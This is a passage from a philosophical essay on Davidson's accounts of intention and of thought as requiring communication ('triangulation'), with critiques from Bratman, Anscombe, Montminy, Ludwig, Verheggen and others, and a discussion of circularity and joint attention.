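Davidson thought that even without a definition of the right way for desires and beliefs to cause an action, his account removed the need for a separate act of will, which might be hard to fit into the natural world. On his account, acting with an intention requires only desires, beliefs and actions, suitably related. He called this a reduction in what there is, rather than a reduction by definition.

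Intentions that are never acted on are a problem even for this more modest claim. In "Intending", Davidson considers someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it, which he calls *pure intending*. There is no action for "the intention of building a squirrel house" to redescribe, so the intention must be some state of the person. People must also be in such states when they do act. Someone writing the word "action" who has only written the "a" already intends to write the "c", and it would be odd if this intention were different in kind from one he had before he picked up the pen.

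Davidson then asks whether this state is something more familiar. He denies that it is a kind of promise to oneself, because a person who changes his mind does not owe himself an apology. He also denies that it is a belief that one will do the thing. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may seriously doubt that he will get all ten, yet he intends to make ten, and if he succeeds he has made them intentionally. Reasons for intending to do something also differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor's reason for intending to shorten sail is that a squall is coming and the boat might capsize, which is not in itself evidence that he *will* shorten sail. Intending is not a kind of wanting either. Davidson says he wants to go to London next week but does not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more.

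In his own proposal, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of judgement. Wanting something sweet corresponds to a *prima facie* judgement that eating a certain thing is desirable in so far as it is sweet. Someone can make this judgement about a sweet they know is poisoned, and also judge that eating it is undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. An *all-out* judgement is the unqualified judgement that the action is desirable, given everything the person believes about the situation. Davidson concludes that to intend to do something in the future is to make an all-out judgement in favour of doing it.

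This places intentions among attitudes we already recognize but does not reduce them. Davidson admits at the end of the essay that he has not shown how to pick out intentions as a kind of wanting without using the concept of intention or will. It is hard to see how he could, because the clearest sign that a person has moved from "desirable in so far as it is sweet" to "desirable" is that she is now set on eating the thing. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, accordingly reads the essay as abandoning the earlier reductive account and treating intention as an irreducible state of the person.

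### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that intentions are states but denies that they are judgements about what is desirable. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (2021) sets out Bratman's main example. Anna can stop at either of two equally attractive bookshops on her way home, but not at both. If intending to do something is making an all-out judgement that it is *at least as good as* the other options, she makes one about each shop and so intends to go to each, although she knows that she can't go to both. If the judgement has to be that an option is *better than* the others, she makes none and so has no intention. But she can simply decide on the first shop, and then she intends to go there and not to the other, although she still thinks them equally good.

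Ulatowski partly defends Davidson, arguing that an all-out judgement can take account of the plans a person already has. He also complains that Bratman's theory does not explain why Anna should choose one shop over the other. The defence does not help if Anna has no earlier plan that favours either shop. The complaint seems to miss the point that she can settle on a shop without a reason to prefer it.

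Bratman (1987) argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that the purpose of intentions is to settle matters in advance. They are parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time and with one another. Once Anna intends to go to the first shop, she can stop deliberating about where to go, work out which bus to catch and arrange to meet Bruno there. Bratman (1984) uses this idea in *Two Faces of Intention* to explain why intentions have to meet a standard that desires do not. Someone who knows they can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both, because no plan that included both could work.

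Bratman uses this standard in an argument about two video games, and the argument also counts against the repairs just described. An ambidextrous player tries to hit a target in each game at the same time. Both targets are difficult to hit. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. Through skill, he hits the first target, and he surely does so intentionally. If this required intending to hit the first target, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard for both. It would then have been irrational of him to intend two things that he knew he could not both do. But his strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that he hit the first target intentionally without intending to hit it. He did intend something, perhaps to try for each target. If Bratman is right, we cannot define doing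 something intentionally as intending to do that very thing and having enough control over the result.

Bratman says he dropped the assumption that intention must reduce to desire, belief and action, and instead described how intentions are systematically related to other states of mind, to reasoning and to what people do. His approach conflicts with Davidson's 1963 account but is compatible with some reductions. Lewis's method needs a description of how a state interacts with beliefs, desires and behaviour, so a functionalist could add intention to the theory and define it along with the other terms. The demand for consistency would be harder to include because it concerns what people ought to intend, which raises the same dispute as the norms of belief.

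### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the approach that most of these proposals share, which is to start with a bodily movement and ask what has to cause it. In *Intention* (1957), she began with intentional action and held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing it. Anna doesn't have to watch her hand to know that she is writing a letter. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*. A spectator's knowledge has to fit what Anna does, but if Anna means to write "Tuesday" and writes "Thursday", the mistake is in what she did.

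On this view, the climber was not acting, because he finds out that he has let go in the same way that the man below him does, by noticing it. Hunter argues that Davidson's early essays, contrary to the usual reading, also require an agent to be aware of what she is doing, and he asks why Davidson never gave this answer. One explanation he suggests is that Davidson also wanted to know which of a person's reasons she acted on. Awareness of the action would not help with that, since the man who poisons Charles may know what he is doing and still be wrong about his motive.

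Anscombe's claim must be stated carefully, because the man making carbon copies intentionally makes ten copies without knowing that he is making ten. Her defenders can reply that he knows he is writing and pressing hard, and that an agent needs to know what she is doing only under some descriptions.

As a definition, the account would be circular. People can tell without looking that a leg has just jerked as they were falling asleep, but the jerk is not an action, so knowing without observation that one's body is moving is not enough. The agent has to know that she is *doing* something, in the sense that excludes such jerks, and that is the sense the definition was meant to explain. The same difficulty arises with Bruno. He would say, without looking, that he is raising his arm, but he *knows* this only if he is raising it, so we cannot use his knowledge to determine whether he is.

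Anscombe could accept all this, because she was not trying to analyse actions as movements plus something else. (Davidson's account of thought also raises the question of whether a circular account can explain anything.) She would add that the search for the right kind of cause is bound to fail, since it treats the agent's knowledge as separate from the action. But her view does not answer Davidson's original question about Charles. The poisoner knows that he is poisoning Charles, and he has two reasons for doing it. If he acted on only one of them, something has to make that true, and the most natural explanation is still Davidson's proposal that this reason caused the act.

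## Davidson's argument from two creatures and a shared object

Davidson's arguments so far have mostly been objections to other people's accounts, but he also held that only someone who has communicated with another person can have thoughts. A human who grew up without any company might find food and avoid snakes but, according to Davidson, would never believe anything.

He gave two arguments for this. The first concerns what a thought is about. It relies on *triangulation*, his term for two creatures reacting to the same object and to each other's reactions. The second concerns the concept of belief, which he thought every believer must have.

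### What a lone creature responds to

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has spent his whole life alone and says "banana" when he sees one. The chain of causes behind his word runs from the Big Bang through the plant's ancestors, the plant and the banana to the light reaching his eyes and the firing of his nerves. The distance problem is to say which point in this chain the word is about. Even if it is about something where the banana is, that thing is also yellow, curved, edible and part of a bunch. The aspect problem is to say which of these features matters. Both problems came up earlier with the frog, and their names come from Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*.

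In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson claims that nothing a lone creature does, however complex, could show that it is reacting to something at a distance rather than to something on its skin. He means that there would be no correct answer as to which it is reacting to, not just that the answer would be hard to find.

Tyler Burge held that a perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes it. Davidson objects that this doesn't single out the banana, because the stimulation of Robinson's nerve endings causes his response just as normally. Montminy considers a better reply, based on perceptual constancy. A banana seems to Robinson to stay the same size as it moves away, although its image on his retina shrinks. He can also recognize it by touch or smell. All these causal routes meet only at the banana and at Robinson's response, so the banana seems to be what his belief is about. But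 we can also group every stimulation, of any of his senses, that would make him say "banana". This group is an even more reliable cause of the word than bananas are, since a wax banana might make him say it and a real one in the dark would not.

Philosophers who appeal to biological function have a different reply. On Millikan's theory, the frog's response is about food rather than any of its other causes, and this doesn't depend on a second creature. Davidson would deny that the frog has a thought, but that is a different objection from saying that its response isn't about anything in particular.

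### Why agreement is not enough

Kripke suggests that Bruno means addition by "plus" if he answers as his community does. Davidson objects that a disposition does not become understanding just because more creatures share it. All the sunflowers in a field turn to face the sun, but none of them is following a rule, and one that faced the other way would not have made a mistake. Davidson also borrows Warren Goldfarb's objection that if nothing settles whether Bruno is going on in the same way as before, it is hard to see what settles whether he is going on in the same way as his neighbours.

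We can also ask why Bruno *ought* to answer as they do. They can punish him when he doesn't, but punishment alone teaches him only that they dislike his answer, not that anything else is wrong with it.

Davidson still thinks Kripke was right to bring in other people. Suppose that everyone in a crowd says "Cow" at real cows, but only one member says it at the plywood cow. There is now a contrast between the usual cases, in which everyone responds alike, and the unusual one, in which someone doesn't, although we could still insist that this creature merely has a different disposition. Davidson says that this contrast makes room for error but doesn't yet explain it. An explanation requires that the creatures themselves, and not just an observer, be able to notice the contrast.

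### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Davidson shows in "Externalisms" how this could come about by adding one element at a time to a hunt:

1. A lioness stalks a gazelle. An observer sees her change course whenever the gazelle does, and says that she is after the gazelle. But the observer has picked out the gazelle because it is what catches the observer's own attention.
2. Another lioness joins in. The observer can now group the responses of the two lionesses at the same times and places, and ask what causes both. They share neither the light entering their eyes nor the activity in their brains, but they do share the gazelle. If one lioness runs the wrong way, the observer can say that she has made an error, although the lionesses can't.
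3. The lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle. Each watches the other as well as the gazelle, and comes to associate the other's movements with the gazelle's. Each is now in a position to notice when the other fails to react in the usual way.

The second step is Davidson's solution to the distance problem. He compares it to surveying, in which lines of sight from two places cross at an object and so fix its position. The third step makes the difference between the usual and unusual cases available to the lionesses. It also means that a human observer is no longer the only one judging which reactions are alike, since each lioness treats some of the other's reactions as alike.

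The creatures don't have to react in the same way. One may run from a danger while the other cowers, and one may say "Cow" where the other says "Vache". But they must do more than respond to each other. Birds flying in formation do that, and Davidson thinks it adds nothing important. A monkey's response to another's alarm call for an eagle does matter, because when the monkey hides, it is reacting to an eagle it may not have seen.

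For Davidson, interacting with another creature over a shared object is not enough for thought. An African bird that cannot break into beehives leads people to them, correcting their course along the way, and then shares the honey. Davidson sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs or intentions, because nothing suggests it has the idea that a belief can be false or an intention can fail.

"The Second Person" also requires communication. To have thoughts, a person must understand someone else and be understood in return, though the two need not use the same words. Davidson's model is a child learning the word "table" from an adult. Both find tables similar to one another, and the adult also finds the child's responses to tables similar. The lines from the child and the adult to the table then cross there. In the introduction to *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson insists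 that the exchange gives the child's word a meaning, rather than the child picking up a meaning that is already there.

### The argument from the concept of belief

"Rational Animals" (1982) argues for the same conclusion without relying on the location of causes. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out its three premises, which are roughly these:

1. Having any propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs.
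2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

It follows that creatures without language have no beliefs, wants or intentions.

The first premise is plausible for people, since Anna can hardly hope that the rain will stop unless she has some beliefs about rain. Davidson applies it to Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree, but Davidson doubts that its behaviour supports attributing all the connected beliefs this would involve. Ludwig answers that our concepts may be too fine for the dog. Several descriptions in our terms may fit its thought equally well, just as we can measure temperature on more than one scale. Our reports of what the dog thinks would then be inexact, but that wouldn't show that it thinks nothing.

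Davidson supports the second premise with an argument about surprise. If Anna believes there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty, she may be surprised. Davidson holds that anyone with beliefs can be surprised, and that surprise involves realizing that one's belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. Montminy replies that "surprise" can't mean the same thing in both claims. If it means being startled and changing one's mind, perhaps every believer is capable of it, but it doesn't require a belief about one's beliefs. If it does require such a belief, there is no reason to think every believer is capable of it.

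This objection seems right. When Anna sees that the street is dry, she can stop believing that it is raining by thinking about the street, without thinking about her belief. Montminy therefore suggests a weaker requirement, that a believer be disposed to change its beliefs appropriately in response to new evidence. A dog might meet this requirement.

For the third premise, Davidson offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the earth, he could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was. Someone who can move can sight the object from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thinks we get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by comparing our view of an object with another person's, and that language connects the two views.

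But one person can also look at the same object twice. In Ludwig's example, someone sees a man standing on a hillside, walks closer and finds a withered tree. Since men do not turn into trees, she has to give up one of her beliefs, and if she has the concept of a false belief, she can apply it to what she thought a few minutes ago. Montminy gives the lone Robinson similar chances to discover his mistakes. A stick in the water looks bent from one side and straight from another, and a stone that he expects to sink bounces off a frozen pond. Ludwig adds that even if we need another creature's point of view, that creature might be a dog that barks up the wrong tree. Davidson can reject this suggestion only by assuming that dogs have no thoughts, which is part of what he is trying to prove.

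Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, distinguishes three things that "the concept of belief" could mean in the argument. It could be the concept that psychologists test by asking whether a child understands that someone else will act on a false belief, only a grasp that there is an objective world, or an intermediate ability to attribute states of mind to others. Roskies argues, partly from research on children and animals, that at least one premise is false on each reading. The premises are all true only if the meaning changes between them, and then the conclusion does not follow.

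Three-year-olds plainly have beliefs but usually fail the standard tests of false belief, so the second premise is implausible on the demanding reading. If having the concept of belief takes only a grasp of an objective world, the premise is easier to accept, but it is then unclear why the concept should require language. Roskies also points out that even if language were the best evidence of belief, it need not be the only evidence. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with the disease have no rash.

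### Whether the other person has to exist

Suppose that Robinson says "banana" in front of a banana the day before he meets his first visitor, and does exactly the same after they have talked. On Davidson's view, only the later utterance can be about a banana. Montminy finds this distinction unmotivated. If the visitor's presence would show that Robinson is responding to bananas, we could say that he was already responding to them. Being able to triangulate would then be enough for his utterance to be about a banana, even if he had never triangulated. Similarly, a surface that would look red to normal observers can be red even if nobody has looked at it.

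Davidson could reply that history matters, as he thinks it does for Swampman. But Robinson, unlike Swampman, has a long history with bananas. He lacks only a history with another person, and Davidson has to show that Robinson needs one.

Montminy also argues that meeting a visitor would not solve the distance problem. He asks us to interpret Robinson's word "banana" as referring to stimulations that come from bananas, rather than to bananas themselves. These include any stimulation that a banana is disposed to produce, even when the banana is hidden behind a wall, so there is such a stimulation wherever there is a banana. If we also take "ripe" to mean "coming from something ripe", then "This banana is ripe" is true in exactly the same circumstances as on the ordinary interpretation.

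If Robinson tells his visitor that they are both responding to a common cause, we can reinterpret the words "common cause" in the same way. If the visitor insists that by "banana" he means a banana, and that he should interpret Robinson as responding to what he himself would respond to, he is assuming that his own words are about things at a distance. That needs explaining for his words as much as for Robinson's.

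Montminy points out that Davidson accepts a similar indeterminacy from Quine, on which nothing settles whether "banana" refers to bananas or to undetached parts of bananas. Davidson does not take this to show that thought is impossible. Montminy sees no good reason to treat the distance problem differently, so he does not conclude from it that nobody thinks about bananas. If some indeterminacy is harmless for people who live with others, Davidson needs to explain why it should deprive Robinson of all his thoughts.

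### What a second creature leaves open

Ludwig objects that two creatures' reactions always have more than one shared cause. Suppose two people watching the news on television cry out together. The picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal in the cable, the cameras in the studio and the events being reported. Choosing the nearest shared cause would not help, because the viewers may be talking about a distant war rather than the screen. The same problem arises without television, since two people who see a cow also share all the causes of there being a cow.

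The aspect problem also remains. Two creatures that respond to cows also respond to large brown shapes, and to anything that is either a cow or a convincing fake. There are also many ways to classify their responses as the same or different. Interpreters usually manage by assuming that other people notice what they themselves notice. This is reasonable for human beings, but Ludwig points out that it is a psychological assumption, and that creatures with very different senses might notice other things. Davidson wanted the publicly observable facts, described without psychological words, to determine what someone thinks, though he denied that thought could be defined in terms of them. If interpreters also have to rely on knowledge of their own minds, those facts are not enough.

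Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, strengthens the objection with a story like Swampman's. In it, an exact physical copy of Anna forms by chance on a desert island and lives there alone. She seems to build a shelter, pick blackberries and complain when the bush is empty. The obvious way to interpret her is as we would interpret Anna. If Davidson is right, what she does is not enough to give her definite thoughts, so some radically different interpretation should fit her equally well.

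Now suppose that a copy of Bruno forms on the other side of the island. If a radically different interpretation fits the copy of Anna, a corresponding one should fit him. When they meet and start arguing about blackberry bushes, the two strange interpretations should fit together as well as the two ordinary ones do. Their meeting therefore does not rule out either pair of interpretations, so it cannot be what makes her thoughts definite.

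### Verheggen's combined argument

Verheggen concedes part of this. She does not think the distance problem is a real problem, since we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as reacting to things around it. She also agrees that *primitive* triangulation, the kind that lionesses engage in, leaves the aspect problem unsolved. But she thinks *linguistic* triangulation, in which the participants talk to each other about what they see, does solve it. Most commentators treat Davidson's claims about the causes of thoughts and about the concept of objectivity as separate arguments. Verheggen combines them, though she admits that Davidson himself never made the connection explicit:

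1. The causes of a person's responses are alike in endless ways, so they do not by themselves settle which likenesses matter to what she means.
2. The speaker herself must therefore treat some causes as the same and others as different.
3. She must be able to distinguish causes that seem the same to her from causes that are the same. Otherwise, anything she said would be correct.
4. She therefore needs the concept of objectivity.
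5. She can have this concept only if she has disagreed with someone else and settled the matter in a way that was not simply up to her.
6. So nobody can mean anything, or have any thoughts, without having communicated.

If this is right, the examples of people discovering their mistakes alone take too much for granted. In one of Verheggen's cases, a solitary woman returns to a blackberry bush and finds no berries. She could conclude that the berries have gone, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen argues that whichever conclusion she draws will count as correct for her, because nobody else has a say. Two people who disagree about the bush have to work out an answer together. They also have to agree on what each of them means by "bush", although they need not use the same word for it. Once they have agreed on that, whether something is a bush is not up to either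 of them. (Verheggen does not require people to do this for every word, since they can learn many words through other words.)

Ludwig replies that two people can disagree in this way only if they already have thoughts and the concept of objectivity. If we grant the same to the solitary woman, she can discover her mistakes too, because acting on a wrong conclusion often has consequences. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen answers that Ludwig is asking for the wrong kind of explanation. He wants to know what the second person adds when we describe everyone's behaviour from outside, without assuming that anyone thinks. Verheggen believes that we can explain meaning only from the point of view of people who already speak, which is also why critics call the account circular. She therefore grants the solitary woman thoughts for the sake of argument, and concludes that the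 woman still could not have the concept of objectivity and so has no thoughts.

The weak point in Verheggen's argument is the fifth step. Suppose the solitary woman decides that this is the bush she picked from last week, which stood next to a rock shaped like a duck. If there is no such rock, she has a reason to change her mind that was not up to her. She could save her view by deciding that she had meant something else by "duck", but two people could agree to do the same. Verheggen is right that company makes it harder for people to treat whatever they say as correct, but this does not show that a person alone cannot avoid doing so.

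Ludwig suggests that Davidson could give up the claim that thinkers must actually have communicated and keep almost everything else. Thought would then require the ability to speak and interpret others, which the solitary copy of Anna has and a dog lacks. This avoids the implausible result that Robinson starts to think only when a visitor arrives. But to deny that dogs think, Davidson would still need the premise that believers must have the concept of belief, and neither the argument about surprise nor the story of the lionesses establishes that.

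## The charge that the account of thought is circular

Critics object that Davidson's account of thought is circular, because it depends on creatures' being aware of something, and awareness looks like a kind of thought. Davidson says that when one of the hunting lionesses runs the wrong way, the other is in a position to notice. But "notices" is one of the mental words that he found recurring in every attempt to define the belief that there is life on Mars.

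### The dilemma about awareness

The charge starts from a gap that Davidson himself points out. The one member of the crowd who says "Cow" at the plywood cow may merely have a different disposition from the rest. To get from there to error, Davidson writes, we must add "something that can count as recognition or awareness" of each other's reactions. The critic then argues as follows:

1. What turns reacting to an object into thinking about it is awareness of another creature's reactions and of the possibility of error.
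2. To be aware of something is either to know that something is so or merely to discriminate, that is, to respond in one way when a thing is present and in another way when it is absent.
3. If awareness is knowing that something is so, it is already a thought, and the account explains thought by thought.
4. If awareness is only discrimination, it is one more disposition, and adding it to the others does not produce thought.
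5. So the account either presupposes thought or fails to explain it.

Suppose two guard dogs usually bark at the same strangers, and one growls at the other whenever it stays silent. If the growling dog knows that its companion has missed a stranger, it already has thoughts about strangers and mistakes. If conditioning has only linked its growl to the combination of a stranger and silence, it has a more complicated habit than most dogs, but it still doesn't take anything to be a mistake.

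Davidson can hardly reject premise 4, because he sees no reason to credit the African bird that leads people to beehives with the idea of a mistake, even though it responds differently when they go the wrong way. Premise 3 is just as hard for him to reject, because he requires a speaker to understand that "That's a table" can be false, and understanding this means having a thought about a sentence or a judgement.

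He also accuses Burge and Kripke of circularity for explaining concepts by the similarities that human beings naturally find. His remedy is to let each lioness group the other's reactions, which does remove the observer's concepts from the account. But when a lioness treats two reactions as alike, either she is classifying them, which is thinking, or she is merely disposed to respond to both in the same way.

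Premise 2 is the best place to resist the argument, because there might be a kind of awareness that is more than discrimination but less than knowing that someone has made a mistake. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill 2001) describes a possible example, in which Molly believes that it is raining, Tom believes that it is not, and Tom is aware of both beliefs. Davidson would say that Tom must understand that one of the beliefs is false. Daniel Dennett holds that Tom need only be sensitive to Molly's beliefs in practical ways, for instance when he tries to deceive her.

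Butterfill thinks they are describing two different abilities. A *mindreader* knows how people acquire beliefs and what they do as a result. An *interpreter* also knows why a belief should lead to one action and not another. Butterfill compares the mindreader to someone who can find her way around Bielefeld with a map but has no idea that it represents the town. She can tell a good map from a bad one by whether it gets her where she wants to go, but she can't explain why the good one works. Likewise, a mindreader can predict that Molly will take an umbrella, and can see that some beliefs lead people into trouble, without understanding what it is for a belief to be false.

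If Butterfill is right, a creature could be aware of differences in belief before it had the concept of objectivity. This helps anyone who wants to describe stages between reaction and thought, but it doesn't defend Davidson against the charge of circularity. He introduced awareness to explain error, and Butterfill's mindreader doesn't understand error. Butterfill also takes knowledge for granted, because he describes the mindreader as knowing things about beliefs.

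### What Davidson concedes

Davidson concedes in "Externalisms" that the triangle is not sufficient for thought. He considers two ways of completing it, which closely match the critic's premises. One is a reduction, which he does not expect, and the other is to add language, which assumes what it was meant to explain. He does not look for a third option. He brings in language because creatures that cannot exchange thoughts cannot take advantage of their shared position. To take advantage of it, each has to recognize the other as a mind located in the same space and time.

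He still believes the appeal to language teaches us something. It is a little surprising that thought, which seems so private, needs the same social setting as language. If the two depend on each other, we can study thought by studying how people come to understand one another's speech. He predicts that further progress will consist of "theory building within the realm of the rational".

Davidson's reply that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient is fair to someone who wanted an analysis of thought, since he never promised one. It is less satisfactory to someone who doubts that the triangle is necessary. We know that fire needs oxygen because we know what burning is, and because a candle goes out under a glass. Davidson has no comparable account of what thinking is, and he can't point to cases either, because whether someone who had always lived alone would think is what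 is in dispute. He therefore still has to argue that the idea of thought without a second creature makes no sense.

The concession also fits badly with some of his other claims in the essay. He says that the triangle fills the gaps Kripke and Burge left, one of which was the difference between having a concept and having a disposition. But by the end he says only that the triangle makes room for the idea of error in the learner's mind, and that how the room gets filled is "probably beyond our powers to tell". On that evidence, the triangle at most narrows that gap.

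### Definitions, explanations and first words

The word "circular" covers several complaints, and Davidson has a better answer to some of them than to others.

A *definition* is circular if it uses the word it defines. Davidson escapes this complaint because he does not define thought. He claims that every thinker has communicated with someone, and such a claim can be sound even if we cannot explain communication without mentioning thought. For example, it is true and worth knowing that every debtor has a creditor, although nobody could explain what a creditor is to someone who had no idea of debt.

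An *explanation* is circular if the fact it cites depends on the fact it is supposed to explain. Suppose we ask why Anna has the concept of a cow while a sunflower has no concepts, and someone answers that Anna is aware that she might mistake other things for cows. If we then ask what makes this awareness more than a reaction, and the answer is that Anna has concepts, we have connected two facts about her without learning why either holds. This form of the charge is the most damaging to Davidson, because he introduced awareness to explain how thinking differs from reacting. Once he grants that nobody can state the difference in other terms, his remarks about awareness describe part of what a thinker is like but do not explain how anything becomes one.

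The third kind of circle would occur in the history of a thinker. If children had to think before they could communicate and had to communicate before they could think, no child could ever begin. Davidson avoids this by denying that either comes first. The process starts with conditioning, which links sounds to things the child sees. At this stage only the adult, who already has concepts, can regard the child's response as a mistake. The child cannot yet doubt whether the sound applies, because doubt requires a concept the child lacks. Thought and communication may then develop together, much as two people become married at the same moment although neither can be married without the other. The comparison shows that such mutual dependence is possible, but it doesn't tell us what happens in the child.

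Lasonen and Marvan (2004), in *Davidson's Triangulation*, defend this part of the account. They point out that before a learner has any thoughts, an adult can correct her so that she goes on as others do. Standards of similarity can also apply to her reactions before she is aware of those standards. They distinguish three charges of circularity against triangulation, argue that Davidson can meet the first two, and suggest a way of meeting the third. But they find that their response raises a further question. If the learner does not yet have to be aware of herself, the other creature and the object, it is unclear why the other creature must already be able to speak or think.

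It is hard to see why the child's partner must be a thinker from the start. If early corrections work by conditioning, they would work just as well coming from a dog trained to bark whenever the child said "Cow" at a horse. Davidson could reply that the child has to end up communicating and therefore needs someone to communicate with, but this explains only why the partner must be a thinker by the end.

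His own remarks about teachers make the difficulty worse. He says that every teacher learned from an earlier one, back to a stage at which nobody was more of a teacher than anyone else, and he declines to speculate about how the process began. But if there was once no thought anywhere, and thought requires communication, then creatures that could not think must have become thinkers in one another's company. So thought can arise without a partner who already thinks, even if a child today needs one.

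### Red things and things that look red

A circle in a definition can be harmless. Colour is the usual example, and Lewis's pair of definitions, one of "red" and one of the sensation of red, belongs to the same family. Consider the following definition:

A thing is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light.

Suppose we define a red thing as one that looks red to people in daylight. The definition contains the word "red", so it does not reduce colour to anything else. Yet someone could use it to sort a crate of tomatoes by showing them to people in daylight and asking how they look. Nobody has to know beforehand which tomatoes are red, because "looks red" describes how a thing seems, and a thing can look red without being red. A definition can be circular because it contains the word it defines, or because nobody can apply it without already knowing what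 the word applies to. The definition of "red" is circular in the first way but not obviously in the second.

The definition would become circular in the second way if "normal light" meant light in which red things look red. We would then have to know which things are red before we could tell whether the light was normal. The definition probably can't avoid this altogether, since we may have no other way of saying exactly which light and which eyes are the right ones. In practice, though, we need only good reason to call a tomato red, and we have it if the tomato looks red in noon daylight to a few people who have passed a test for colour blindness.

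The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson allowed for accounts of this sort in *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992). He contrasted analysis that breaks a concept down into simpler ones with *connective analysis*, which traces how concepts depend on one another without treating any of them as the foundation. On this approach, circularity is no objection if the circle is wide enough to be illuminating. The statement that red things are the things that are red is too narrow a circle to teach anyone anything. But someone who learns how being red is connected with looking red can understand why we take a cloth to the window to check its colour, and why colour blindness is a defect of sight.

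Width is not a reliable test, however, because adding synonyms from several languages would widen the trivial circle without making it more informative. A better test is whether the account rules out any case we can describe. Unlike the trivial statement, the definition of "red" does this. It rules out a red wall that is really white and looks red only at sunset, and a red surface that no normal person could ever see as red in any normal light.

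An account that passes this test can still be false. The claim that only creatures over a metre tall can think excludes every newborn baby, but that is no reason to believe it. We also have to ask whether the exclusion can be justified to someone who doesn't already accept the account.

### What Verheggen's account excludes

Verheggen agrees that Davidson's account is circular but denies that it is viciously circular. Speakers must settle which features of the things around them their words are about, and we can think of them as doing this only if we already think of them as having a language. The account therefore gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for meaning something, though she still considers it constructive.

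She also argues that the circle is unavoidable. Suppose someone says that a word gets its meaning from a picture in the speaker's mind, or from a disposition to utter it in certain situations. A picture could represent many different things, and a disposition fits many different meanings, as Kripke's example of "quus" showed. The same is true of the things outside us that cause us to speak. Something has to select one of the possibilities. On her view only a speaker can do so, by taking the picture or the cause in a certain way, and that speaker already means something by it. Sultanescu (2020), in her *Introduction* to a symposium on the argument, likewise holds that it shows why some circularity has to remain and why no reduction of meaning can succeed.

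That conclusion is premature. Millikan would answer that natural selection can favour one of the possibilities without anyone having to take anything in a particular way, as it did when the beaver's splash came to represent danger. Theories like hers have trouble with fine-grained contents, but unless they fail, Verheggen's argument does not show that the circle is unavoidable.

Alexander Miller raised the worry about triviality by asking Verheggen whether she could describe linguistic triangulation as anything more than "a process that ensures that S means what he says he means". In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, she admits that she cannot describe, without using words like "means", how a particular person came to mean *table* by "table". But she can say that the person's past must include many conversations about things that both speakers could perceive, and disagreements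 through which the person came to distinguish how things are from how they appear.

This condition excludes a thinker who has always been alone. We can apply it to Robinson without first finding out whether he thinks, because whether he has ever met anyone depends on who landed on his island. In this respect the account is as usable as the definition of "red". But it can only rule out thought, not establish it. If we find two creatures making noises at each other over a dead gazelle, we can conclude from the account only that they may think if their noises are conversation, and whether the noises are conversation depends on whether the creatures mean anything by them.

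Sultanescu contrasts Verheggen's view with the quietist views of McDowell and Barry Stroud, on which we seem unable to say much more than that words mean what they do because we mean what we do by them. That claim rules out almost nothing, so there is a real difference between Verheggen's circular account and one with a smaller circle.

It is harder to say whether she has good reason to exclude the solitary thinker. Her remark that her conditions are "far from uncontroversial" shows that they are not trivial, but the support for them has to come from her claim that only people who talk to each other can settle a disagreement in a way that isn't simply up to one of them. Ludwig rejects this claim, and it seems to have a counterexample in the solitary woman who looks for a rock beside her blackberry bush and doesn't find it.

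The circularity does weaken one of Verheggen's objections to Ludwig, which is that he imagines a solitary speaker without giving any clue to what made it possible for her to have a language. Verheggen admits that nobody can fully explain what makes language possible for two people either, except by describing them as already speaking, so she can't reasonably demand such an explanation from Ludwig. Her case against the solitary speaker then rests entirely on the disputed claim about disagreement.

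Circularity is therefore not the main fault in her account. If the claim about disagreement were true, we would have learned something surprising about thought, even from a circular account. Removing the circularity would not improve the account if that claim is false.

### Joint attention as a way into the circle

Davidson wrote in 1999 that because thought and language depend on each other, theorists have no "entering wedge", meaning nowhere to start explaining them. In *Joint attention, triangulation and radical interpretation*, Brinck (2004) thinks there is a starting point, and that children already use it around their first birthday.

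Brinck starts with someone trying to understand a complete stranger. To know what the stranger's words mean, the interpreter needs to know what he believes, and to know what he believes, she needs to know what his words mean. Triangulation was supposed to help by identifying the object he is talking about. But Brinck argues that if triangulation involves only reactions, it cannot explain how the two people converge on one object, and if it requires beliefs about each other's beliefs, the interpreter faces the same problem again. Brinck mentions that John Fennell noticed this tension in 2000 and concluded that it could not be resolved.

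An interpreter has to identify what the stranger is responding to before she interprets him, even if human beings tend to find the same things similar. To group his responses, she has to know what prompts them, because he may wave his hand as a greeting on one occasion and to keep cool on another. She also cannot assume that he is responding to whatever stands out to her, since what stands out depends on what a person expects, and the two of them may expect different things.

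Brinck's solution is *joint attention*, in which people attend to the same thing as a result of attending to each other. She gives three conditions for it:

1. Each attends to the other's attention as directed at something and about it, even when nothing in the surroundings stands out.
2. They make contact, usually by meeting each other's eyes, so that each is attending to the other's attention.
3. They look back and forth between each other and the object.

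Suppose Anna has seen someone hide something in one of several identical boxes. Bruno has not, and the two share no language. She makes a sound, catches his eye, looks at the box and then back at him. Nothing about that box would have attracted his attention, but he follows her gaze because she is evidently interested in something. If a dog runs past and Anna glances at it, Bruno doesn't take her to be pointing it out, because she doesn't look back and forth between him and the dog.

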